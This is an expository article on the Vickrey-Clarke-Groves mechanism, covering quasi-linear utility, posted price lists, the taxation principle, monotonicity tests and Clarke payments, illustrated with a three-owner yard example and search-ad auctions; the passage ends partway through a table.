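# Setting truthful payments from rivals' willingness to pay: personal posted prices and the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

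## The choice problem, quasi-linear utility and maximal willingness to pay

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a method for making a group decision when each member alone knows what each outcome is worth to her. Each member states her valuations in money, the group takes the outcome with the highest total, and a member whose statement changed the result may have to pay. For any given outcome, her charge depends only on what the others stated, so she has no reason to lie. The method belongs to mechanism design, the part of economic theory that starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it.

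William Vickrey described the idea in 1961 for markets in private goods. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves independently rediscovered it about a decade later, unaware of Vickrey's work, according to *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976). Clarke applied it to public goods, which everyone in a group shares. By 1976 his papers had made very little impression on economists, partly because the idea runs against their intuition and partly, Tideman and Tullock thought, because Clarke's writing was hard to read.

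Suppose three flat owners share a yard and will build one thing in it: a bicycle shed (a), a vegetable garden (b) or a parking space (c). They already have the money to build any of them, so any charges serve only to make the owners report their preferences honestly, and the proceeds go to someone outside the group. The table gives the most each owner would pay to have a project instead of the one she likes least.

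| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 9 |

If total willingness to pay is the test, they should build the shed. But each owner knows only her own row, and the others have to rely on what she reports. The problem is to set what each owner pays so that nobody gains by exaggerating.

If agents pay nothing, they have a reason to exaggerate. Agent 2 gets her worst project if everyone is honest. If she claims that the garden is worth 9 to her, its total rises to 13 and she gets her favourite for free. Agent 3 can respond by claiming 11 for the parking space, which then leads with 14, and agent 1 then has a reason to claim even more.

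Charging people what they report gives them a reason to understate instead. Agent 1 would pay 10 for the shed, which leaves her no better off than if the group had built the parking space and charged her nothing. If she reports 9.5, the shed still wins by 11.5 to 11 and she saves half a unit. Agent 3, who would owe 2, has the same incentive. But if each of them takes off 0.6, the shed falls to 10.8 and the garden wins, although it is worth less to the group. Nisan's textbook chapter, *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, explains that bidders in a single-item auction inflate their bids when the item is free and understate them when the winner pays her own bid. How far to understate depends on the other bids, which a bidder usually cannot see. *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) focuses on understatement. If a government taxes people in proportion to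 the demand they reveal for a public good, they reveal less than they have, and the group ends up with too little of the good.

Voting without money does no better. Agents 1 and 3 prefer the shed to the garden, agents 1 and 2 prefer the garden to the parking space, and agents 2 and 3 prefer the parking space to the shed, so majority rule produces a cycle. Another voting rule could break the cycle, but the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem limits deterministic rules that accept any ranking of three or more alternatives and can select each of them. If no voter can ever gain by misstating her ranking under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that it always selects the same person's favourite. Payments can avoid this problem because money can measure how much agent 1 prefers the shed to the garden, while a ranking records only that she prefers it.

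### The terms

An *alternative* is a possible collective outcome, and the group will choose exactly one. Each *agent* submits a *report*, a list with one number for every alternative, which may or may not be honest. A *choice rule* uses the reports to select an alternative, and a *payment rule* uses them to set what each agent owes. Together the two rules form a *mechanism*. In the yard example, the choice rule selects the alternative with the highest total and breaks ties by a fixed order that ignores the reports. The example does not yet have a payment rule. VCG uses the Clarke payment, which depends on the reports of an agent's *rivals*, meaning all the other agents. Agent 3 is therefore agent 1's rival even though both prefer the shed to the garden.

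For our purpose, we lose nothing by studying only mechanisms that collect lists of numbers, even though real groups haggle, bid in rounds or vote in stages. Suppose that in some elaborate procedure every agent has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. Then an organiser can ask the agents for their valuations and play those strategies for them. The outcome and the payments stay the same, and honest reporting is now each agent's best strategy. Nisan proves this result, the revelation principle, in a few lines.

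An agent's *value* for an alternative is her utility from it when she pays nothing. Her utility is *quasi-linear* if it equals the value of the chosen alternative minus her payment:

u(a, z) = v(a) − z

Here z is the payment, and the formula makes one unit of money worth one unit of utility however much she has already paid. This assumption can fail because of budget limits or wealth effects. Clarke assumed there were no income effects in his original paper. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2020), in *Mechanism design without quasilinearity*, study what remains possible without the assumption.

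A mechanism is *truthful* if honest reporting is at least as good for an agent as any other report, whatever the others report. The literature also says strategy-proof, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible. Write v for an agent's true values, v′ for any other report she might send, r for her rivals' reports, x for the choice rule and t for her payment. The condition is then

v(x(v, r)) − t(v, r) ≥ v(x(v′, r)) − t(v′, r)

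for every v, v′ and r. The requirement is severe, because it must hold for every r, including reports that are themselves lies. An agent therefore has no need to guess what her rivals value or whether they are honest. Much of economics, as Nisan points out, works instead with probabilities that everyone knows, and asks only that honesty be best on average. In another respect the condition is mild, since the inequality is weak. Agent 2 could overstate the garden by half a unit and the shed would still win, by 12 to 11.5. Truthfulness does not require that such a lie hurt her, only that it gain her nothing.

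Two further conditions limit what an agent pays. *Individual rationality* means that an honest agent is never worse off than if she got her worst alternative and paid nothing. *No subsidy* means that the mechanism never pays money to an agent. In the yard example, if everyone is honest and the shed is chosen, these conditions allow agent 1 to pay anything from 0 to 10 and agent 3 anything from 0 to 2. Agent 2 must pay zero because the shed is her worst alternative.

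Individual rationality in this sense is a weak condition. Tideman and Tullock consider a proposal to pull down one person's house and turn the site into a park. If the others report a larger gain than the owner's loss, the proposal passes. The owner gets her worst alternative and pays nothing, so the condition holds even though she has lost her house. Tideman and Tullock's remedy is to set constitutional limits, outside the mechanism, on what a group may put to the choice. They also explain that one cannot simply compensate losers for the losses they report, because an agent who expected to lose would then report a bigger loss.

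### What "posted" means here

One can read the VCG payment rule as a price list for each agent, with one price for every alternative. These prices are "posted", a word the literature uses in two ways. In *Personalised versus Posted Pricing from Samples* (Kleer, van Leeuwaarden and Noordenbos, 2026), a posted price is a single price that the seller offers to every customer. *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare* (Kuwahara and Mikami, 2026) studies a seller with several buyers and defines a posted-price mechanism as one in which each buyer faces her own price, which may depend on a public signal and on the other buyers' reports, but not on her own report. She gets the good at that price if her report is at least as high, and otherwise she gets nothing and pays nothing.

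The price lists in VCG are posted in Kuwahara and Mikami's sense. An agent can take or leave a price, but her report can't change it. VCG calculates each agent's prices from her rivals' reports, rather than setting them before the agents arrive as a shop would, so they can differ between agents and from one occasion to the next. The simplest case is Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Raising her bid can change whether a bidder wins, but not the price she pays if she does.

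The word "personal" can also mislead. Kleer and colleagues use "personalised pricing" to mean charging each customer the most she is willing to pay, which requires the seller to know that amount. Agent 1 would then pay 10 for the shed and gain nothing. A *personal price* in the VCG sense is specific to one agent but doesn't depend on her own willingness to pay.

In a collective choice, all three agents get the same project, so agent 1 cannot buy the shed for herself while agent 2 buys the garden. Taking a price therefore means paying the amount on one's own list for the chosen alternative. An agent's report can change which alternative is chosen, but not the prices on her list. Clarke's paper has the same structure for a public good that comes in larger or smaller quantities. Each participant faces a schedule of prices, equal to the marginal cost of supply minus the demand that all the others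 have revealed, and she cannot change it by misstating her own demand.

### Maximal willingness to pay

The table described its entries loosely as the most each owner would pay. The exact definition comes from Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, and it does not require quasi-linear utility. An agent's *maximal willingness to pay* for an alternative a is the payment p(a) at which she is indifferent between a at that payment and her worst alternative for free:

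u(a, p(a)) = u(worst alternative, 0)

The willingness to pay p(a) is the charge at which she likes a exactly as much as her worst alternative for free. At no charge, she likes a at least as well as her worst alternative. Ma and colleagues assume that her utility falls continuously and strictly as she pays more, and that a large enough charge makes any alternative worse than the worst one for free. Exactly one charge therefore makes her indifferent, and it is never negative and equals zero for the worst alternative itself. This is also the most she can be charged for a under individual rationality, because at any higher charge she would prefer her worst alternative for free.

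Under quasi-linear utility the definition becomes a subtraction. The left side is v(a) − p(a) and the right side is the value of the worst alternative, so

p(a) = v(a) − lowest value

Agent 1's values are 12 for the shed, 6 for the garden and 2 for the parking space. Subtracting the lowest value, 2, from each gives 10, 4 and 0, which is her row in the table.

Adding 100 to all her values makes them 112, 106 and 102, and subtracting the lowest, 102, gives 10, 4 and 0 again. Values of −1, −7 and −11 would produce the same row, though they would describe someone who dislikes everything on offer. The constant doesn't affect the group's decision either. Using agent 1's raw values instead of her willingness to pay raises the column totals from 12, 11 and 9 to 14, 13 and 11, so the shed still leads the garden by 1. The constant also doesn't affect what she would prefer at given prices, because she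 compares v(a) minus the price of a with v(b) minus the price of b, and adding the same number to both doesn't change which is larger.

The mechanism therefore needs the differences between an agent's values but not their overall level. If agent 1's values doubled to 24, 12 and 4, her row would become 20, 8 and 0, and the shed would win by a wide margin. The differences are measured in money, so a total of 12 against 11 means only that the three owners together would give up more money for the shed than for the garden. A rich owner's unit counts for as much as a poor owner's, and the totals don't show whether agent 2 deserves to end up with her worst project.

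The irrelevance of constants also explains why individual rationality here takes the worst alternative as its baseline. Nisan's version instead requires that an honest agent never end with negative utility. Under that version, a mechanism could charge agent 1 up to 12 for the shed if her values were 12, 6 and 2, but someone would have to pay her if they were −1, −7 and −11, even though her preferences between the projects are the same in both cases. With the worst alternative as the baseline, the mechanism could charge her at most 10 in either case. Ma and colleagues note that for truthful mechanisms the two versions agree if values can be any non-negative numbers.

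### Switching from one alternative to another

Willingness to pay starts from an agent's worst alternative, but the group will often be comparing two others. How much more would agent 1 pay for the shed than for the garden? Suppose the garden would cost her z, and let d be the extra amount that makes her indifferent between the two. Then v(a) − (z + d) = v(b) − z. The z cancels, and

d = v(a) − v(b) = p(a) − p(b)

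For agent 1 this is 10 − 4 = 6. If the garden is free, she will pay up to 6 for the shed, and if the garden costs 3, she will pay up to 9. The extra amount is 6 whatever the garden costs, and the price lists rely on this property of quasi-linear utility.

It follows that an agent's differences add up. Agent 1 would pay 4 to move from the parking space to the garden and 6 to move from the garden to the shed, so she would pay 10 to move from the parking space to the shed in one step. This may not hold for real people. Tideman and Tullock read differences the same way in their three-voter table, but they also describe a voter who would pay $22 for the first of two such moves and $32 for the second, but only $50 for both at once, because having paid the $22 would leave him poorer. No single scale of numbers can represent all three amounts, so he has to report the one that fits most closely.

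A difference can also be negative. Switching from the garden to the shed is worth 0 − 7 = −7 to agent 2, which means that she would pay up to 7 to prevent it. The same switch is worth 6 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 3, so the shed's total exceeds the garden's by 6 − 7 + 2 = 1. Switching from the parking space to the garden raises the total by 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, and switching from the parking space to the shed raises it by 10 − 3 − 4 = 3. These margins are consistent, since 2 + 1 = 3, and the cycle that arose under majority rule disappears. The vote counted each agent equally in every comparison, however little she cared about it. Agents 2 and 3 therefore outvoted agent 1 when the choice was between the parking space and the shed, although together they would pay at most 7 to have the parking space instead of the shed, and she would pay up to 10 for the reverse.

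## Writing a mechanism as price lists, and testing whether it is truthful

The three flat owners have a choice rule, which is to build the project with the highest total, but they still need a payment rule. They could invent payment rules and check each one against the truthfulness inequality, but they would have to compare every report an agent might send with every other, for every combination of her rivals' reports. The taxation principle makes this search much easier. Any truthful mechanism is equivalent to offering each agent a price list that she cannot influence and choosing the alternative she likes best at those prices.

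*Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces the result back at least as far as a 1979 paper by the economist Peter Hammond, and the name to Roger Guesnerie in 1981. The name fits because an income tax works the same way, with a schedule that fixes what a person owes at each income while she decides how much to earn. The principle now appears in textbooks. Nisan proves the version used here, and Vohra covers it in *Mechanism Design* under Guesnerie's name for it.

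### The two conditions

Take a deterministic mechanism, in which the same reports always produce the same alternative and the same payments. It is truthful exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. The *price condition*: once her rivals' reports are fixed, an agent's payment depends only on which alternative the mechanism chooses. If two of her possible reports lead to the same alternative, they cost her the same.
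2. The *best-buy condition*: the chosen alternative is the best buy on every agent's price list at once. An agent's best buy is the alternative with the highest value minus price, going by the values she reported.

The price condition makes it possible to write a price list. We write agent 1's list by holding her rivals' reports fixed and considering every report she could send. If some report gets her the garden, the garden's price is what she pays with that report. If none does, the price is infinite. *Endogenous shareholding auctions* (Mackenzie and Trudeau, 2026) calls the outcomes that an agent can obtain by varying her own report her option set.

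An infinite price means that the agent can't get an alternative no matter what she reports, so nobody ever pays it. Without infinite prices, the best-buy condition would be too strict. Suppose the group will never build the parking space, whatever the owners report. Agent 3 would love to have it for free, but no lie will get it for her, so her wish for it doesn't make the mechanism untruthful. Setting its price to infinity removes it from the comparison.

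Which projects an agent can get depends on the reports she is allowed to make. If the highest total wins and agent 1 may report any number, she can get any project by reporting a large enough value for it, so all her prices are finite. Now suppose she may report at most 5 for any project, and her rivals report their values from the table. The shed's total is at most 7 and the parking space's is at least 9, so she cannot get the shed, and her price for it is infinite.

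### Proving the principle

Suppose both conditions hold, and fix the rivals' reports. The agent's price list is then fixed too, and whatever she reports, she gets some alternative at its listed price. If she reports honestly, the best-buy condition gives her the alternative with the highest true value minus price. A lie can only get her an entry from the same list, so it cannot make her better off. In *A Revelation Principle for Dominant Strategy Implementation*, Schwartz and Wen (2008) compare this to shopping in which the mechanism optimises for the agent, so a false report may worsen the result but cannot improve it.

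For the other direction, suppose a truthful mechanism violates the price condition. Two reports, v and v′, both get the agent the shed, but she pays 5 after v and 3 after v′. If v is her true valuation, she can report v′ instead, still get the shed and save 2. This contradicts truthfulness, so the price condition must hold. The argument works because any report the mechanism accepts could be the agent's true valuation.

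Now suppose the price condition holds but the best-buy condition fails. An honest agent gets the shed, which leaves her with 4 after paying, but the garden would leave her with 6 at its listed price. That price is finite, so some report would get her the garden. She gains 2 by sending that report instead of the honest one, which again contradicts truthfulness.

Both directions of the equivalence use quasi-linear utility only to compare alternatives at given prices. Ma and colleagues note that the equivalence extends to any utility that falls strictly as the payment rises. Without quasi-linear utility, the difficulty is finding price lists that satisfy the best-buy condition.

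### Leading every agent to the same alternative

The price condition is easy to meet, because it holds whenever we compute each agent's prices from her rivals' reports alone. The best-buy condition is much harder, because the group will build only one project and it has to be the best buy on three separate lists.

In Vickrey's second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid. A natural first attempt is therefore to set each flat owner's price for a project at the most that any one of her rivals would pay for it. The last column shows which project each owner would buy at these prices.

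| | Shed | Garden | Parking space | Best buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's prices | 2 | 7 | 6 | Shed (10 − 2 = 8) |
| Agent 2's prices | 10 | 4 | 6 | Garden (7 − 4 = 3) |
| Agent 3's prices | 10 | 7 | 3 | Parking space (6 − 3 = 3) |

No owner can influence her own prices, but at those prices each owner prefers a different project. If the group builds the shed because it has the highest total, agent 2 owes 10 for a project that is worth nothing to her. She would do better to report 9 for the garden, which would then win and cost her 4. Making every project free fails in the same way, because each owner has a different favourite.

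Infinite prices offer a cheap way to produce agreement. A *constant rule* chooses the same alternative whatever anyone reports. Ma, Meir and Parkes, in *Social Choice for Agents with General Utilities*, write both this rule and a dictatorship as price lists. In the yard, a rule that always builds the shed and a rule that makes agent 2 the dictator have these lists:

| | Shed | Garden | Parking space |
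|---|---|---|---|
| Always the shed: every agent's prices | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Agent 2 as dictator: her prices | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 as dictator: prices for agents 1 and 3 | ∞ | 0 | ∞ |

Both rules satisfy both conditions. Under the constant rule, nobody has a choice. Under the dictatorship, agent 2 can have any option for free, and her report fixes her rivals' lists so that each of them can get only her favourite. A mechanism can also charge a dictator fixed prices. If agent 2 faced prices of 0, 5 and 0, she would net 0, 2 and 3, so the group would build the parking space. That would then be the only option with a finite price on the other two agents' lists.

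Some rules lie between these extremes and give several agents some influence. Schwartz and Wen consider two island residents who may build a bridge that neither values enough to pay for alone. Suppose the bridge costs 12, neither resident values it at more than 10, and they build it only if both agree to split the cost equally. Each resident's price for the bridge is 6 if the other reports a value of at least 6, and infinite otherwise. The price of having no bridge is always zero. If their values are 9 and 5, the second resident's best buy is no bridge. The first would pay 6, but her price is infinite, so her best buy is also no bridge.

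The rule is truthful and the payments exactly cover the cost, but the residents go without a bridge that is worth 14 to them and costs 12. Some such loss is unavoidable because, as Schwartz and Wen recall, no truthful rule for this problem can build the bridge exactly when it is worth its cost, collect exactly that cost and leave neither resident worse off than without it. They also use price lists to find the best truthful rule for a sale between one buyer and one seller when no outsider may add or remove money. That rule is a fixed price, which both can take or leave. In an example with uniformly distributed values, the traders gain 11% less from it than from the best rule that makes honesty optimal only on average.

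Auctions have a version of the same difficulty, because bidders can want different things but their purchases must be compatible. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006) observe in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation* that a seller of identical units with a single buyer can post any prices that rise with the number of units, and the result is truthful. With two or more buyers, each buyer's price list generally depends on the others' reports, and the designer must check, for every combination of reports, that the buyers don't together choose more units than exist.

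*GemNet* (2024), which uses neural networks to design auctions, calls this requirement menu compatibility. After training, the system adjusts the prices over a grid of possible bidder values until no two bidders can end up with the same item. *BundleFlow* (2025) extends learned price lists to bundles of many items for a single bidder. It leaves auctions with several bidders to future work because adjusting the prices becomes too complex.

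When an agent has two equally good best buys, her price list doesn't determine which one she gets, so the mechanism needs another rule to choose an alternative that is a best buy for everyone. That rule can be much more complicated than the prices. Dobzinski (2018), in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, constructs a two-player auction in which each player faces the same list whatever the other reports. Because of ties, working out who gets what still requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

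### Two payment rules that fail

The principle gives a two-step test of a proposed rule. The first step holds the rivals' reports fixed and checks whether any two reports by one agent lead to the same alternative but different payments. If none do, the second step lists her price for each alternative and checks that the rule always chooses the one with the highest reported value minus price. The rule must pass both steps for every agent and every combination of reports, so a single failure is enough to reject it.

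Under the pay-your-bid rule, each agent pays what she reported for the chosen alternative. If agent 1's rivals are honest, she gets the shed whether she reports 10 or 9.5 for it, and she pays the amount she reported. The same alternative has two prices, so the rule fails the price condition, and one can't write it as a price list.

A large market ran on this rule for several years. In 1997 Overture, then called GoTo, began auctioning ad positions next to search results, and each advertiser paid her own bid for every click. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) shows why the bids would not settle. Suppose advertisers 1, 2 and 3 value a click at $10, $4 and $2 and compete for two slots. Advertiser 2 bids $2.01 to be sure of a slot, so advertiser 1 needs to bid only $2.02 for the top one. Advertiser 2 then bids $2.03, advertiser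 1 replies with $2.04, and so on. The advertiser who could react fastest had an advantage, which encouraged spending on software that changed bids automatically.

In February 2002, Google introduced the *generalised second-price auction*. The highest bidder gets the top slot, the second-highest gets the next slot, and so on. For each click, an advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser just below her. These auctions brought in more than 98% of Google's $6.14 billion revenue in 2005. With one slot, the rule is Vickrey's auction. With several slots, it still meets the price condition, since an advertiser's bid affects which slot she gets but not what that slot costs her. Google's advertising materials referred to Vickrey.

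But the rule fails the best-buy condition. Suppose the values are still 10, 4 and 2 per click, and the top slot gets 10 clicks and the lower one 9. If advertisers 2 and 3 bid honestly, advertiser 1 can get the top slot at 4 per click by outbidding advertiser 2, or the lower slot at 2 per click by outbidding only advertiser 3.

| | Clicks | Value to advertiser 1 | Price on her list | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
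| Slot 1 | 10 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Slot 2 | 9 | 90 | 18 | 72 |

An honest bid of 10 puts her in slot 1, where she nets 60. If she bids 3 instead, she drops to slot 2 and nets 72, because she loses one click worth 10 to her but saves 22 in payments. Edelman and colleagues give a similar example with slots that get 200 and 199 clicks, where underbidding raises her gain from $1,200 to $1,592.

A rule can pass the truthfulness test at one set of reports and fail it at another. When the slots get 200 and 100 clicks and the bids are 10, 4 and 2, advertiser 1 nets 1,200 in the top slot and would net only 800 in the lower one. Edelman and colleagues confirm that nobody gains by lying at these bids. But if advertiser 2's bid rises from 4 to 9, advertiser 1 nets only 200 in the top slot and would still net 800 in the lower one.

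The problem is the prices, since honest bids already put the advertisers in the right slots. When the slots get 10 and 9 clicks, that assignment gives the advertisers a total value of 100 + 36 = 136, and swapping the top two would reduce it to 130. Under Clarke prices for the same two slots, which the next section works out, slot 1 is advertiser 1's best buy.

### Testing the choices without seeing the payments

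Adding two best-buy inequalities gives a test that uses only the reports and choices. This is useful when payments are secret, or when a designer wants to know whether a choice rule is worth pursuing before she looks for prices.

Fix the rivals' reports and write t(a) for the price of a on the agent's list. Suppose that the mechanism chooses a when she reports v, and b when she reports v′. If it is truthful, a is the best buy for v and b is the best buy for v′:

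v(a) − t(a) ≥ v(b) − t(b)

v′(b) − t(b) ≥ v′(a) − t(a)

Add the two lines. Both prices appear on both sides, so they cancel, and rearranging gives

v′(b) − v′(a) ≥ v(b) − v(a)

This condition is *weak monotonicity*. If a change in one agent's report moves the choice from a to b, her reported value for b minus her reported value for a must not have fallen. In the yard, agent 2 can move the choice from the shed to the garden by raising her report for the garden from 7 to 9. Her reported value for the garden minus that for the shed also rises from 7 to 9, so the condition holds.

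An auditor can use this on a rule whose payments she has never seen. In a supplement to their paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues test the max-min rule, which makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible and is often associated with the philosopher John Rawls. In their example, two agents receive one object each, X or Y. Agent 2 values X at 1 and Y at 2 throughout.

| Agent 1's report | Lower value if agent 1 gets X | Lower value if agent 1 gets Y | Agent 1 receives |
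|---|---|---|---|
| X: 4, Y: 10 | 2 | 1 | X |
| X: 0.5, Y: 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Y |

In the upper row, agent 1 values Y at 6 more than X, and she receives X. In the lower row, she values Y at only 1.5 more than X, and she receives Y. The outcome switches from X to Y even though her preference for Y has weakened, so the rule violates weak monotonicity. No prices can make the rule truthful, because Y would have to cost at least 6 more than X to keep her honest in the upper row and at most 1.5 more to keep her honest in the lower row. This result depends on which valuations agents may report. Nisan notes that max-min rules can be truthful when a single number describes each agent's whole valuation.

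The auditor has to compare cases in which only one agent's report has changed. Another example in the supplement shows why. Two agents can each take or refuse a service at a price equal to twice the other's reported value minus 10. This rule is truthful because neither agent can influence her own price. If both values are 9, the price is 8 and both accept. If both values are 11, the price is 12 and both refuse. An auditor comparing only these two cases could wrongly conclude that the rule is not truthful, because both agents value the service more in the second case and neither gets it. An auditor who can run the rule on invented reports can avoid this mistake by changing one report at a time.

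The weak monotonicity test checks only whether some price lists might make the choice rule truthful, so passing it doesn't show that the actual payments do. The highest-total rule always passes. When only agent 2's report changes, the other two owners' totals stay the same, so the choice can switch from the shed to the garden only if she raises her reported value for the garden relative to the shed. The auditor will therefore find nothing wrong with the choices when the owners pay their bids, or when they pay nothing, although neither system is truthful.

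### When weak monotonicity is enough

Sometimes no such lists exist even though every pair of reports passes. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with one agent, three alternatives and only three possible valuations:

| Valuation | a | b | c | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0 | 55 | 70 | a |
| v₂ | 0 | 60 | 85 | b |
| v₃ | 0 | 40 | 75 | c |

The choice moves from a to b between v₁ and v₂, and the value of b minus the value of a rises from 55 to 60. The choice moves from b to c between v₂ and v₃, and the value of c minus the value of b rises from 25 to 35. The choice moves from c back to a between v₃ and v₁, and the value of a minus the value of c rises from −75 to −70. So all three pairs satisfy weak monotonicity.

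An agent with valuation v₁ will choose a only if b costs at least 55 more than a. An agent with v₂ will choose b only if c costs at least 25 more than b. So c must cost at least 80 more than a. But an agent with v₃ values c at only 75 more than a, so she will choose c only if it costs at most 75 more. At a difference of 80, she would claim to have v₁ in order to get a. No price list satisfies all three requirements.

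The contradiction appears only in the full loop of three valuations. Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987 that a choice rule has truthful prices exactly when no loop of any length contains such a contradiction, a condition called cyclic monotonicity. Weak monotonicity requires checking only loops of two, which is far less work, so economists have looked for sets of possible valuations, called domains, where this shorter check is enough to guarantee truthful prices.

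Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that weak monotonicity is enough to give a deterministic rule truthful prices on two kinds of domain. One contains every non-negative valuation that respects a given ranking of the alternatives, which may be partial or empty. An auction of several objects fits if the only restriction is that extra objects never reduce a bidder's value. The other kind covers alternatives that everyone ranks in the same order, such as one, two or three identical units, with an upper limit on the value of each further unit. In *Weak monotonicity suffices for truthfulness on convex domains*, Saks and Yu (2005) extended the result to every convex domain, given finitely many alternatives and quasi-linear utility. A domain is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its valuations.

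The yard qualifies if the owners may report any numbers, or any numbers between 0 and 100. The example with three valuations doesn't, because the averages of those valuations are missing. Adding the line segments that join the three valuations isn't enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues extend the rule to the sides of that triangle, and it still passes every pairwise check even though no prices make it truthful. The valuations inside the triangle must also be possible.

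A rule that uses chance can pass every pairwise check on a convex domain even though no payments make it truthful. In the supplement's example, a buyer may receive up to two identical units and values the first at v₁ and the second at v₂, both between 0 and 1. She gets at least one unit with probability (v₁ + 2v₂)/3 and both with probability v₂/3. A higher value for the second unit raises her chance of getting the first, but a higher value for the first doesn't affect her chance of getting the second. Truthful prices would require those two effects to be equal. The example relies on a continuous range of lotteries. *Monotonicity and Implementability* (Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues) proves that on convex domains, weak monotonicity still guarantees that truthful payments exist when a random rule has finitely many possible lotteries.

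Ashlagi and colleagues also prove a converse for rules that may use chance and may sometimes choose nothing. If valuations in a domain vary in at least two independent directions, and the domain is not convex even after adding its boundary points, then some such rule passes every pairwise check but has no truthful prices. This result applies to gross substitutes, a standard assumption about bidders under which raising the price of one item never makes a bidder give up another. However, Ashlagi and colleagues cite non-convex domains on which weak monotonicity still guarantees truthful prices for every deterministic rule.

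## Computing each agent's prices from what her rivals would pay

Some price lists must make the highest-total rule truthful, because the rule passes the weak monotonicity test and the flat owners may report any numbers. To find an agent's prices, we calculate how much her rivals would pay to replace each alternative with another. The calculation is simplest with one rival.

### One rival

Suppose for now that agents 1 and 2 own the yard by themselves.

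| | Shed | Garden | Parking space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 3 |

Agent 1's prices come from agent 2's row. Agent 2 likes the garden most and would pay 7 to have it instead of the shed and 4 to have it instead of the parking space, so agent 1's prices are 7 for the shed, 0 for the garden and 4 for the parking space. Likewise, agent 2's prices come from agent 1's row. Agent 1 would pay 6 to have the shed instead of the garden and 10 to have it instead of the parking space, so agent 2's prices are 0 for the shed, 6 for the garden and 10 for the parking space. The next table shows what each project is worth to each agent minus her price for it.

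| Net gain | Shed | Garden | Parking space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| Agent 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 3 − 10 = −7 |

Both agents choose the garden, which also has the highest total. Agent 1 gets it for free and agent 2 pays 6. Agent 1 prefers the shed by 6, but switching to it would cost her 7, the amount agent 2 would lose. She therefore wants to switch only when she would gain more than agent 2 would lose. Likewise, agent 2 pays 6 for the garden because agent 1 loses 6 by not getting the shed, and she is willing to pay it because the garden is worth 7 more to her than the shed.

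### Several rivals

When agent 3 returns, each agent has two rivals. We add up the rivals' reports and treat them as if they were one person. The price of an alternative is then the rivals' highest total minus their total for that alternative:

t(j) = max R − R(j)

The first step is to find R(j), the sum of the rivals' reported willingness to pay for each alternative j. The largest of these sums is max R. The agent owes the price of whichever alternative the group chooses, which is the Clarke payment.

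| | Shed | Garden | Parking space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's rivals (agents 2 and 3) | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Agent 2's rivals (agents 1 and 3) | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Agent 3's rivals (agents 1 and 2) | 10 | 11 | 3 |

Subtracting every entry from the highest number in its row gives the three price lists.

| | Shed | Garden | Parking space | Best buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's prices | 7 | 2 | 0 | Shed (10 − 7 = 3) |
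| Agent 2's prices | 0 | 8 | 6 | Shed (0 − 0 = 0) |
| Agent 3's prices | 1 | 0 | 8 | Shed (2 − 1 = 1) |

The shed is now the best buy on all three lists. The group builds it, and the agents pay 7, 0 and 1. Each agent has a different free alternative, because each pair of rivals would choose a different project if they decided without her.

Agent 1's rivals would have built the parking space without her. With the shed instead, agent 2 loses the 3 that the parking space is worth to her, and agent 3 loses 4 because her value falls from 6 to 2. Agent 1 pays their combined loss of 7. Agent 3 pays 1 because her rivals would have built the garden, and the shed is worth 6 more than the garden to agent 1 but 7 less to agent 2. Agent 2 pays nothing because her rivals would have built the shed anyway.

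An agent's price for a project is also the amount of support she must add to get it chosen. If agent 1 reported zero for the other two projects, she would have to report at least 7 for the shed to raise its total from 2 to the parking space's 9. Ma and colleagues similarly describe the VCG payment as the part of an agent's bid that mattered in getting the alternative chosen. An agent whose report changes the outcome is called *pivotal*. Agents 1 and 3 are pivotal here, and agent 2 isn't.

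Exaggeration no longer helps. If agent 2 claims, as before, that the garden is worth 9 to her, the garden wins 13 to 12, but she pays 8 for something worth 7 and ends up 1 worse off than if she had been honest. Agent 1 gains nothing by understating either. If she reports 9.5 for the shed, the shed still wins and she still pays 7. If she reports 8.5, the garden wins 11 to 10.5, and she pays 2 and nets 2 instead of 3.

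Agent 2 can still change what somebody else pays. If she reports 7.5 for the garden, the shed wins and she pays nothing, as before, but agent 3's price for the shed rises from 1 to 1.5. An agent who cares only about her own value and payment has no reason to do this. Bonanno (2015) notes in an open-access game theory textbook that the case for truthful bidding in second-price auctions depends on the same assumption. It is not a dominant strategy for a spiteful bidder, who wants the winner to pay as much as possible, or for a generous one, who wants the winner to pay as little as possible.

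### Why everyone's best buy is the same

The three owners want different projects, so it may look like luck that their price lists all lead to the shed. A line of algebra shows that it isn't. Let p(j) be what alternative j is worth to an agent. Her net gain from it is

p(j) − t(j) = p(j) + R(j) − max R

On the right, p(j) + R(j) is the whole group's total for j. The last term, max R, is the same for every alternative and depends only on her rivals' reports. Her net gain is the group total minus a number she can't affect, so it is largest where the group total is largest. Since the group total doesn't depend on whose prices we are computing, the same alternative is best for everyone.

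In the yard, the three numbers to subtract are 9, 12 and 11.

| | Shed | Garden | Parking space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group total | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Agent 1's net gain (total minus 9) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
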